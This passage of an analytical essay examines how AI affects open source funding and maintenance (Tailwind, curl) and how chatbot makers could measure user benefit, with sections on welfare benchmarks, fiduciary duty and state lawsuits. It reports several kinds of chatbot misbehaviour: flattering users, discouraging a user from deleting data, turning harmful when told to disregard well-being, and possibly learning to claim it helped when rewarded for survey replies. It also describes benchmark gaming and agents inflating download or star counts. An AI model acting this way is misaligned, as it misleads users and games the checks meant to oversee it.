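v = ζ^θ / (1 + ζ^θ)

Here ζ is how productive AI-mediated use is compared with direct use, and θ is how readily people switch between the two. If both kinds of use are equally productive, half of users choose AI. If AI-mediated use is a third more productive, 70% of users choose AI when θ is 3, one of the two values Koren and colleagues prefer.

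The model's crucial assumption is that maintainers earn only from direct users, so π falls in proportion to 1 − v. The table shows the results of its formulas when v is 70%. In the first column, developers build with AI but users still deal with packages directly. In the second, users have switched to AI too.

| Change from a world without AI | Only developers use AI | Users also switch to AI |
|---|---|---|
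| Projects started | +16% | −74% |
| Packages shared | No change | −70% |
| Average quality of shared packages | +5% | −5% |
| Benefit to users | +5% | −36% |

In the second case, AI makes each package about 49% more useful, but users lose more from having fewer packages to choose from. As many developers would start projects as before only if the reward per user fell by no more than 11%, but here it falls by 70%. To close the gap, AI-mediated users would have to bring in at least 84% as much as direct users, or 84% of maintainers' income would have to come from sources that do not depend on how people use the package, such as grants.

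These results are less certain than the paper's title suggests. The loss to users depends on the assumption that people switch between direct and AI-mediated use more readily than they switch between packages. Under the reverse assumption, the same formulas would give users a net gain, even though the number of packages would still fall by 70%. Koren and colleagues infer how readily people switch between direct and AI-mediated use from experiments and the rapid spread of AI coding tools, but they had to borrow their estimate of switching between packages from research on video games.

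The model also leaves out vendors that sell software to large businesses. These vendors can charge for access whether or not anyone reads the documentation. Large enterprises accounted for more than 69% of the market for open source services in 2022.

I think the most important omission is AI's possible effect on maintenance costs. The number of packages depends on the ratio of rewards to maintenance costs (π/τ), so an AI that cut those costs by 70% would offset a 70% fall in rewards. An AI that created more work for maintainers would worsen the decline in packages.

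### Tailwind's downloads and income

The best-known case of this kind is Tailwind CSS, a free toolkit for designing web pages. The company behind it, Tailwind Labs, made money by selling website templates and components, mostly for a one-time payment. Customers found these products through the toolkit's documentation.

In January 2026 Tailwind's creator, Adam Wathan, laid off three of the company's four engineers. He said that visits to the documentation had fallen by about 40% since early 2023 and revenue by close to 80%, Koren and colleagues report. Yet Tailwind was about three times as popular as when those visits peaked, Wathan said on his podcast, as quoted by the software security company Socket.

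The layoffs became public because someone proposed making the documentation easier for AI models to read, which would have helped users. Wathan replied that this would bring even fewer people to the website and so to the paid products. A company that needs page views has a reason to reject an improvement that saves users a visit.

Tailwind's figures fit the model's prediction that use can rise while income falls, but lost visits alone cannot explain the fall in income. If visitors had kept spending at the same rate, a 40% fall in visits would have cut revenue by 40%. Revenue fell 80%, so the average visit must have brought in only a third as much as before.

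Wathan gives several possible reasons in *What happens when AI starts competing with your open source business?* from Startups for the Rest of Us. Most web developers had already heard of Tailwind, which is a problem for a business that sells to each customer once. Tailwind also faced more free competitors, and people could ask an AI to generate a design instead of buying a template. He thinks AI is a big part of the cause but not necessarily all of it. In the model, AI only diverts visitors, but at Tailwind it also competed with the product that funded the free software.

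The outcome was better than the model would predict. Wathan's account of the layoffs spread widely, and sponsorship from many companies soon covered the firm's costs. In September Shopify took on the team. Nichols (2026) describes the deal as an acquisition in *Tailwind finds “stable, long-term home” with Shopify acquisition*. Wathan (2026) says in *Tailwind Labs is joining Shopify* that Tailwind will stay free and that the team will keep maintaining it. However, the company has stopped selling its products to new customers.

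The popular package therefore remained available to its users and to AI companies, whose agents build with it. But three engineers lost their jobs, and the project now depends on one large company's continued interest. A less famous package would be much less likely to find a sponsor after a bad year, and even less likely to find a buyer.

Some companies fund maintainers more broadly. Sentry, which sells tools for finding software errors, raised its annual budget for open source from $750,000 to $1 million in 2026, according to *We just gave a million dollars to Open Source maintainers* (Miricioiu, 2026). Koren and colleagues cite an estimate that organisations contribute $7.7 billion a year to open source, mostly as employees' time. They also propose that AI companies share subscription revenue with maintainers according to how often agents use each package, much as a music service pays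 for songs. This would tie income to use again, but would also give maintainers a reason to inflate their packages' usage counts.

### What downloads and stars count

A package's download count is easy to inflate because it records requests for the package, not how many people use it. Many teams test their software on servers that download its packages again for each test. An AI agent that starts every task in a fresh workspace can do the same. Suppose a programmer used to trigger five downloads of a package a day and now runs ten agents that each download it for eight tasks a day. The daily count rises from 5 to 80, although the package still has one user. Someone who wanted to mislead sponsors could also raise the count deliberately with a script that downloads the package repeatedly.

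A package's downloads also rise when a popular package depends on it, because anyone who installs the popular one gets both. These downloads can reflect real value, since the package may do essential work that nobody notices, but they are a poor measure of how many people chose it.

Tailwind's published figures show how hard download counts are to interpret. Starry Hope's *Tailwind Layoffs Hit 75% of Team as AI Kills Revenue* gives about 75 million downloads a month around January 2026, or roughly 17 million a week. In September, Wathan reported over 110 million installations a week. The number of developers using Tailwind is very unlikely to have grown sixfold in eight months. The two figures may cover different packages or sources, and agents may account for some of the rise. Tailwind is certainly popular, since companies such as Reddit and Cloudflare use it, but its download count does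 not measure how many people would miss it.

GitHub stars have a different weakness. Anyone with an account can star a project, whether to save it for later, congratulate its author or return a favour. One person can open many accounts or pay others to add stars, and an agent that can operate a browser could add them too.

Even a few fake stars could change a project's standing. Koren and colleagues report that only about 10 million of 125 million GitHub projects have ever received a star, so one star from a friend puts a project ahead of roughly 92% of the rest. Faking enough stars to rank among the most popular projects would take far more effort. Large differences in stars are therefore more informative than small ones, though they still measure attention better than usefulness.

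### curl and the flood of bug reports

The open source project curl, a tool for transferring data over the internet, is the easiest place to study whether AI reduces or increases the work of maintaining software. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, works on it full time and publishes unusually detailed records. Phones, cars, televisions and online services all run curl, and its team estimates roughly 30 billion installations.

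From 2019, curl paid people who found vulnerabilities, which are faults that an attacker could exploit. It paid more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities. Then chatbots made it easy to write a report that looked expert. Koren and colleagues cite Stenberg's figure that 20% of the security reports curl received in 2025 were worthless AI text. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026) gives an example of a report about a function that did not exist and a crash that had never happened. Such reports took almost no effort to write, so even a slim chance of a reward made them worth sending, while maintainers could spend hours disproving each one.

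curl stopped paying rewards at the end of January 2026. It also moved its security reports from HackerOne, a service for handling them, to GitHub. *curl security moves again* (2026) calls the move a mistake, and curl returned to HackerOne in March, still without rewards.

Stenberg (2026), in *ignore the slop*, wrote in October that false reports had been practically gone since spring, even though every one of the hundreds of reports from the previous few months had involved AI. Ending the rewards probably discouraged some people from submitting bad reports in the hope of payment. AI models also improved over the same period, so curl's records cannot show how much each change contributed.

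AI has improved curl. In *curl up 2026 summary* (2026), Stenberg says that scanning the code with AI tools led to 200 to 300 fixes in eight to ten months, probably including a dozen or more for vulnerabilities. He considers these tools much better at finding security flaws than older code analysers. The team also uses AI alongside human reviewers to check proposed changes, and he says the code it accepts would be worse without the AI reviews. Bun, another open source project, used AI agents to translate its whole program into Rust and also reports a gain.

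Reports from outsiders have also helped curl, but the project cannot control how many arrive. By May it was receiving more than one security report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate. On several days in late October, it received about ten. Stenberg says assessing a report takes hours to days, and better reports take longer because maintainers can't dismiss them at a glance. He was now working more than his usual 50 or so hours a week, and his wife had raised concerns about his hours for the first time.

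### Forty-five vulnerabilities or five

In late October, the curl project joined a free scanning service that Anthropic runs for open source projects. A few days later it received an automated email reporting 45 vulnerabilities. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) describes what the maintainers decided after checking them all.

| Maintainers' verdict | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability, all of low severity | 5 | 11% |
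| Ordinary bug | 36 | 80% |
| Not a bug | 3 | 7% |
| Wrong, with a fix that would have created the vulnerability | 1 | 2% |

The scan did very well at finding bugs, since 41 of its 45 findings were real problems. But it overstated the number of vulnerabilities ninefold, partly because the curl team had recently raised its threshold for calling a minor fault a vulnerability.

A company that sells AI for security work can advertise the number of vulnerabilities its models find, but users of curl benefit only if the fixes protect them. Stenberg says AI tends to find problems no user has ever run into, such as those caused by combining options in a way nobody would. If each of the 45 reports took four hours to assess, the team spent 180 hours on them, or 36 hours for each low-severity vulnerability. It might have used that time to fix faults users had complained about.

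Stenberg wrote that curl might reconsider taking part if the findings stayed this trivial. But the team can't ignore minor reports. Vulnerabilities go into a public catalogue, CVE, and if curl refuses to list a real one, the reporter can appeal and have another body list it. Customers who pay for support also expect secure releases.

Ignoring reports would also mean missing serious faults. In October, curl released a version ahead of schedule because of one report of "a rather significant flaw", according to Stenberg's *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*. The release also fixed 21 lesser vulnerabilities. AI had played a part in every recent report, so it probably helped find the serious flaw too. The reports made users safer, but most of the resulting work fell on a small team that could not choose when to do it.

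The curl team's latest response is to share the work of assessing and fixing vulnerabilities. Stenberg (2026) explains in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* that since 26 October people must report all but the most serious ones in public, so that anyone can help. Attackers can read the reports too, and may have slightly longer to exploit a fault before the next release. Stenberg accepts this risk because the key maintainers are overloaded and over 90% of reports in recent years fell below the "high" severity level.

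### More code to review

AI has also increased how much code people contribute to projects. Koren and colleagues cite a study of 170,000 GitHub developers which estimated that AI wrote about 30% of American contributors' new Python functions by the end of 2024. Developers who adopted AI made 3.6% more code contributions per quarter. The difference may be larger now, because the study predates agents that can write and submit a whole change by themselves.

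Those figures measure how much developers submitted, not its quality. Maintainers who judged AI patches that had passed a benchmark's tests would have merged only about half of them. At curl, pull requests written partly with AI rose steeply in the autumn of 2026. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*, says he does not mind this if the changes are good, but that quality varies. Some contributors paste in long AI explanations, and he suspects they do not understand the code they submit.

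More contributions can leave a project with fewer improvements if its maintainers have no more time to review them. Suppose a maintainer can review ten pull requests a week. At first ten arrive and six are good, so the project gains six improvements. Then agents raise the number to 30. Twelve are good, twice as many as before, but they make up only 40% of submissions. If the maintainer picks ten at random, the project gains an average of four improvements a week, two fewer than before, even though GitHub's count of pull requests has tripled.

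Maintainers would do better with a quick way to pick out good pull requests, and AI reviewers like those at curl may provide it. curl has also limited each contributor to two open pull requests at a time, whether or not they use AI. This gives someone whose agent can produce 20 changes in an afternoon a reason to choose the best two and check them before submitting.

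## Measuring benefit directly and holding firms to it

A maintainer can judge a contribution by reading it, but a chatbot company can't read millions of conversations, and it would often need to know what happened afterwards to tell whether a conversation helped. It can ask users later, take a feature away from some of them and compare the results, or measure outcomes such as exam marks. These methods cost more than counting clicks, so a company that earns money from clicks may not use them unless a promise, a duty or a law requires it to.

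### Asking again a week later

A company could pick conversations at random and ask the users a week later whether the answer helped, what they did with it and whether they regret it. By then, a woman who asked how to request a pay rise may know how the meeting went.

Sending the question costs almost nothing, but many people will ignore it. Suppose the answers helped 60% of users, and 12% of those users reply, compared with 6% of the rest. Then 75% of the replies will be positive. This bias matters less when the company is comparing two versions and it affects both similarly. But a flattering version may also make the people who like it more likely to reply. The company can check for this by paying a small random sample of users enough that nearly all of them answer.

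If about 70% of users say an answer helped, a company needs roughly 33,000 replies for each of two versions to reliably detect a difference of one percentage point between them. If 10% of people reply, it would have to ask 660,000 people, or about 0.06% of ChatGPT's weekly users.

A company could inflate the result by asking only after conversations that seemed to go well, so an outside auditor should draw the sample. Asking a week later also misses mistakes that users never discover. Someone whose chatbot wrongly took her side in a quarrel may still think the advice was fair.

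### Taking a feature away

In a randomised withdrawal test, a company switches off one feature for a random group of existing users and compares them with users who keep it. The feature might be the chatbot's memory of past conversations, or its offer to do more at the end of an answer. Removing one feature at a time could show which features affect loneliness. Zhao and colleagues' experiment could not show this because it removed AI assistants altogether.

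The test has to last long enough for people to adjust to losing the feature. Anyone who relies on it will struggle for the first few days without it, even if it was doing them no good, so after a one-week test the company could mistake dependence for benefit. After six weeks, when people have lived with both versions, the company could let them choose whether to switch the feature back on. It could still distort that choice by hiding the switch or nagging people to press it.

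Withdrawal annoys some users and can harm them. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (Lange, 2026) cites research on an AI companion whose maker changed its behaviour without telling users. The share of posts about mental health in the users' online community then rose about fivefold. A company should therefore ask permission before it removes anything people are attached to, even though users who agree may differ from those who refuse.

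### Measuring outcomes

An outcome trial measures results that somebody else can check. For example, a company could give each student one of two versions of a chatbot for a term, then have their schools set an exam that students take without AI. The examiners would not know which version each student had used.

A trial comparing two versions needs about 1,570 students per version to detect a difference of 0.1 standard deviations, enough to move an average student from the 50th percentile to the 54th. At $50 a student, the trial would cost about $157,000. Detecting a difference half that size would cost four times as much. A large company could afford a few such trials a year, but not one for each of dozens of candidate versions.

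The company could use those few trials to check its cheaper measures. If the versions that produce better exam results also score better on the seven-day question, the company has some reason to trust the question for similar work.

Outcome trials are easy to report selectively. A company that measures 20 unrelated outcomes has about a 40% chance of seeing what looks like a clear improvement in at least one, even if nothing has changed. Announcing the main outcome before the trial starts prevents selective reporting, provided somebody outside the company compares the announcement with the published result.

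### Keeping a measure out of training

If training rewards a model for good replies to the seven-day question, the model might learn to tell users how much it has helped them. The company can avoid this by leaving the question out of the reward signal and using it only to check finished versions of the model.

Even then, the measure slowly becomes less reliable with repeated use. Suppose a version that leaves users slightly worse off has a 5% chance of passing the check by luck. If engineers submit ten such versions, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. The company should therefore limit the number of attempts and test each version on new users. It should also use the measure to reject bad versions, not to pick the highest scorer, and have the check run by staff whose pay does not depend on growth.

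### A test plan for one update

After withdrawing a GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users, OpenAI promised that experts' doubts could block future launches, but did not say how strong those doubts would have to be. The plan below suggests a threshold for an update that adds a new reward signal to a chatbot.

| Step | What the company does | What halts the update |
|---|---|---|
| Blind review | Twelve reviewers compare conversations with the old and new versions, without knowing which is which, and write down any faults | Four or more name the same fault in the new version |
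| Test for that fault | Staff write 1,000 messages likely to expose it and send them to both versions | The fault is clearly more common in the new version |
| Four-week A/B test | Random groups of users get each version and later answer the seven-day question | The new version could plausibly be more than one percentage point worse |
| Holdback | A random 1% of users keep the old version for six months | People with the old version report clearly more benefit |

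When at least four reviewers independently name the same fault and the A/B test does not measure it, their doubts outweigh a good A/B result. The launch then waits until staff have tested for that fault. If they find nothing, the update goes ahead, so reviewers cannot stop a launch over a matter of taste.

Suppose each reviewer has a 10% chance of naming a particular fault that isn't there. Four or more will then agree on it by chance less than 3% of the time. If there are five such faults that reviewers could wrongly name, the company should expect a false alarm in about one update in eight. If a fault is real and each reviewer has a 40% chance of noticing it, the rule will catch it 77% of the time. A false alarm means some extra testing, which is probably worthwhile if the rule catches about three in four real faults.

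The plan takes more than a month even before the holdback, which is too long to use it for every small change. But a company can't rely on its own sense of which changes are small, since OpenAI had expected the flattering update to be fairly subtle. It would be safer to use the full plan whenever engineers change a reward signal, the chatbot's memory or its personality.

Managers could still undermine the plan by choosing reviewers who rarely object. If reviewers finish and date their notes before the A/B test begins, an auditor can at least see when managers overruled them.

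### Benchmarks for welfare

Some researchers score how chatbots treat people in invented scenarios, which is cheaper because it needs no real users. One such test, HumaneBench, comes from Building Humane Technology, a public benefit corporation. *Are Chatbots Acting In Our Best Interest?* (Rumage, 2025) reports that HumaneBench's developers gave 15 models 800 scenarios and scored the answers against eight principles, including respect for users' attention and their long-term well-being. In one scenario, a user wanted to delete the personal information they had shared. GPT-4o replied that the data made their conversations unique and asked what was worrying the user.

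All 15 models behaved acceptably on most criteria under ordinary conditions. When the test's developers told them to disregard human well-being, more than two thirds became actively harmful and only four continued to behave well. This finding matters most for products built on another company's model, where the product's maker writes the instructions. The developers also meant the test to show how a user's own words might steer a model, but a lonely user's messages would rarely influence it as strongly as an explicit instruction.

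Instructing models to put well-being first raised their HumaneBench scores by an average of 16%, according to the news site ForkLog. A company could build such an instruction into its product, where it might help users, or add it only to the version it submits for testing. Building Humane Technology hopes to certify humane models, which would give companies more reason to add the instruction only for testing. HumaneBench also scores single answers, but one of its developers acknowledges in *The measurement problem we can't ignore* that finding out whether a model encourages dependence means tracking it over time.

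ImpactBench, from the MIT Media Lab and several universities, has 809 metrics based on the criteria of 26 benchmarks, including HumaneBench (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026, *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*). Some metrics describe behaviour a chatbot should show, such as encouraging users to examine their own reasoning, and others describe behaviour it should avoid, such as encouraging excessive use. For each metric, one AI model plays a teenage or adult user and tries to get the chatbot to fail in a conversation of up to six turns, which another model then judges.

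In 48,540 simulated conversations, ten chatbots showed the desired behaviour in 68.7% of the tests that looked for it and avoided harmful behaviour in 53.1% of the remaining tests. They did worst on learning, where they avoided harmful behaviour, such as doing a student's task without teaching anything, only 16.3% of the time. The chatbots would probably do better in ordinary use, because experts on the team judged that the simulated user applied significant or extreme pressure in 71% of the conversations they sampled.

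The main check on these scores was whether people agreed with the AI judge, and a majority of experts did in 83.3% of the cases they reviewed. HumaneBench's developers also had people check its automated scores. These checks show that the judges recognise the behaviour reasonably well, but not that people who use a high-scoring chatbot end up better off. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues do base their metrics on research into outcomes, such as evidence that unguided use of AI can weaken learning. A trial comparing the exam results of students who used high-scoring and low-scoring chatbots could test whether the scores predict learning.

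GPT-5.6 Luna, the judge, and Claude Sonnet 5, which played the user, were also among the ten chatbots tested. If an AI judge gives higher marks to answers like its own, its own score will be too high. The headline figures also weight every conversation equally, so a source benchmark with many metrics counts for more even if it matters no more to users. Welfare weights like those Haupt and colleagues derived could correct this.

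Better weights wouldn't stop a company from gaming individual metrics. In one scenario, a learner asks the chatbot to choose between a design course and a programming course, and the chatbot passes if it invites the learner to weigh the options. A company could train its chatbot to end every answer with "What matters most to you?" and pass without giving any useful help.

MIT Media Lab's *Whether AI supports mental health or encourages harm?* emphasises that researchers, not model developers, run the tests, and that anyone can trace a score back to the transcripts. This makes mistakes easier to find. But the lab encourages companies to test their models on ImpactBench before release, and a company that does this repeatedly can tune its model to the benchmark.

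People can also play the users. In the mPACT benchmark, trained psychologists hold long conversations with chatbots, using scenarios that licensed clinicians wrote. This should be more realistic, but it takes far more expert time. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) points out that the benchmark's maker, Mpathic, also earns money by advising leading AI companies on how to improve their models. Mpathic therefore has a commercial interest in how its clients score.

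### What companies have promised

In August 2025 OpenAI wrote about ChatGPT, "Our goal isn’t to hold your attention, but to help you use it well." It also said it was "improving how we measure real-world usefulness over the long term". That could mean something like the seven-day question, but the announcement gave no method, date or target.

OpenAI has kept the parts of its promise that outsiders can see. For example, it introduced break reminders the same day. Two months later it aimed to increase daily users by 5%, which did not break the promise because the promise covers time spent, not return visits.

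Other parts are much harder to check. OpenAI says it holds itself to one test, whether its staff would feel reassured if someone they loved turned to ChatGPT for support, but only OpenAI can say whether it passes. Outsiders also can't see how often reviewers' doubts have blocked a launch. OpenAI could publish a yearly count of delayed and cancelled updates, with the reasons, without giving away many secrets.

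A written rule also needs a test. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy when the company launched the flattering update, but none of the launch checks measured it. By contrast, Anthropic's promise to keep Claude free of ads is easy to check, because any user would notice an ad.

### A duty of loyalty

A company can withdraw a voluntary promise, but Lange argues that the makers of AI assistants already owe their users a fiduciary duty, the kind that requires a trustee to act in the interests of the people whose money she manages.

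Someone who has used an assistant for months relies on it more as she tells it more about her life, but she can't inspect its training or check whose interests it serves. The company controls how the assistant behaves and can change it at any time. Lange argues that the company has a fiduciary duty to her because it designs the assistant to appear to act for her, and so invites her trust. The user's reliance and the company's control are not enough on their own to create this duty, since employers also have power over their employees' interests without being their fiduciaries.

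Lange applies the duty of loyalty to a company's choice of metric. Loyalty requires optimising for feedback that tracks users' benefit. Satisfaction ratings are an imperfect proxy, so a company that relies on them may only be careless. It becomes disloyal if it knows the ratings mislead and does nothing because a correction would reduce engagement. Metrics tied to retention or revenue create a conflict of interest when they shape how the assistant treats people. The company is then in breach even if no user suffers, just as a trustee is in breach if she invests the trust's money in a venture she profits from, even if the venture succeeds.

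The company must remove such a conflict if it can. Otherwise it must keep the conflict from influencing decisions about users, for example by separating the growth team from the staff who design training, allowing independent reviews and recording the reasons for each decision. If that fails, it must stop the activity. Lange also proposes a duty of care, under which a company that could detect a slowly growing harm from its records must look for it. This would require companies to measure welfare to some extent, but as Lange acknowledges, it would also require them to watch their users more closely.

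Legal scholars have objected to an earlier proposal to treat online platforms in general as fiduciaries. According to Lange, they worry that the conflict of interest is part of the platforms' business, that the duty would be hard to enforce at scale, and that calling companies fiduciaries might displace stronger regulation. Lange responds by limiting the duty to assistants that people use over long periods and presenting it as an addition to regulation.

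That reply barely addresses enforcement. Lange's measures are reforms for companies to make, and users could not seek them as remedies in court. Lange also warns that companies may adopt weak versions to claim compliance. The argument also depends on how closely each company ties engagement to training. Every subscription business profits from retention, so an auditor would need to show that this interest had changed the assistant's behaviour. The best evidence would be records of why a company chose a reward signal or rejected a version.

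Lange does not settle what companies owe people who have to use an assistant, such as employees with AI targets.

### Chatbot laws and the state suits

Most of the legal action so far concerns what chatbots say to vulnerable people. California has passed a law that, according to Rumage, regulates how companion chatbots handle conversations about sex, suicide and self-harm. A company could follow such rules and still train its chatbot to maximise the time users spend with it.

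On 14 October 2026, eight states sued OpenAI in their own courts under their consumer protection laws. Iowa alleges that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people to hurt others or kill themselves (Levy, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, 2026). Arizona alleges that it sometimes discourages teenagers from sharing personal information with their parents. The states also argue that OpenAI engineered ChatGPT to be agreeable and engaging to win users' trust (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). They want financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards (Scripps News, *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children*, 2026).

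OpenAI replied that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections", including parental controls and break reminders, and that it wants policies for the whole industry. It also said that nearly nine in ten teenagers who use ChatGPT use it for learning, information, skill-building or productivity, and that teenagers spend an average of under 15 minutes a day on it.

The last figure is good evidence that most teenagers don't use ChatGPT heavily, but it is weak evidence about the few described in the lawsuits. If 97 of every 100 teenagers spent ten minutes a day with it and the other three spent almost three hours, the average would still be under 15 minutes. Someone who uses ChatGPT mainly for homework may also turn to it in a crisis.

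Florida went further in a suit it filed in June. According to ArcaMax, the state alleges that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to prolong conversations by agreeing with users, because longer conversations produce more data and make people more likely to subscribe. Florida wants a court to order changes to OpenAI's business practices, which could include what OpenAI trains its models for if the state proves its claim. To prove it, Florida would have to show that OpenAI pursued longer conversations, which OpenAI has publicly denied.

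Harvey's *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* (2026) reports that a coalition of 42 states demanded records in June on sycophancy and on how OpenAI keeps users engaged. ConsumerAffairs' *States are probing OpenAI's impact on children and vulnerable users* reports that the demand also covers retention and that OpenAI says it is cooperating. The documents could show which metrics OpenAI used and what its staff knew about them, although a subpoena doesn't restrict the use of any metric.

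The legal commentary *OpenAI and the Multistate AG Investigation* sets out a theory that would apply to a reward signal itself. A company might commit an unfair practice if it designs a product to win users' approval in a way that makes it less accurate, knows about the conflict and launches the product without adequate tests. OpenAI's flattering update is the obvious case, but it could be hard to prove that the company knew about the conflict, since OpenAI says its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy.

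Consumer protection law may also help hold companies to their promises. The Arizona Attorney General's Office says its suit is about deception over ChatGPT's safety. If a company promised not to pursue attention but its internal records showed that it had done so, a state could make a similar argument about engagement. Companies might respond by keeping their promises or by making vaguer ones.

Meta's settlement over social media shows that legal action can restrict usage directly. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay $18 billion and set a default limit of two hours a day on Facebook and Instagram for people under 18, according to *Meta to pay $18 billion and make sweeping app changes* (Kovac, 2026). The limit caps a harmful habit without requiring anyone to measure benefit, but Meta still decides what young users see during those two hours. The same limit on ChatGPT would rarely take effect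 if most teenagers' use is close to OpenAI's average.

### Who decides what is good for a user

Anyone who measures welfare has to decide what counts as welfare, and many adults would rather not have a company or a state decide it for them. Lange includes this objection in the proposal. Suppose a company makes its assistant disagree with users more often because it thinks this is better for them. It expects to lose some engagement, and it announces the change and its reasons in advance. Lange argues that the company still does wrong, even if it is right about what is good for users, because they never authorised it to reshape the assistant around its own view of their good. Lange exempts changes made to obey the law, prevent abuse or protect minors.

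This could make sycophancy hard to fix, since users who enjoy a flattering assistant haven't authorised a blunter one. But Lange also treats flattery as a breach of the company's duty to be candid with users. Few people sign up for an assistant expecting it to mislead them, and participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments often mistook flattery for objectivity. A company that stops its assistant from endorsing false claims therefore gives users what they thought they already had. It has a weaker case for removing a warm tone that some users deliberately chose.

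The seven-day question and the withdrawal test mostly avoid paternalism, because users themselves judge whether they benefited. Welfare benchmarks are more open to the charge. Andalib Samandari, who helped develop HumaneBench, told Rumage that its principles are "our view on what being humane means" and that other cultures may want something different. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues count it as a weakness that a chatbot led with a recommendation when a user was choosing between two jobs. Under a similar OpenAI policy, ChatGPT should help users think through questions such as whether to leave a boyfriend instead of giving an answer. That is a sensible default, but an adult who has already thought the question over should be able to get a second opinion.

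A company that goes back to training on clicks or thumbs-up is still judging what is good for users, because it assumes that this is whatever they like at first sight. It can't avoid making such a judgement, but it can choose one that users would be more likely to accept if they knew about it.

A state could require companies to disclose which measures they use in training and launch decisions, and to publish what users say a week after using the product. Prescribing one official measure of welfare for everyone would impose a disputed definition and give companies a new number to game. With disclosure, adults could still choose a chatbot that flatters them, but they would be more likely to know that it does. States have a stronger case for limiting children's use than adults'.
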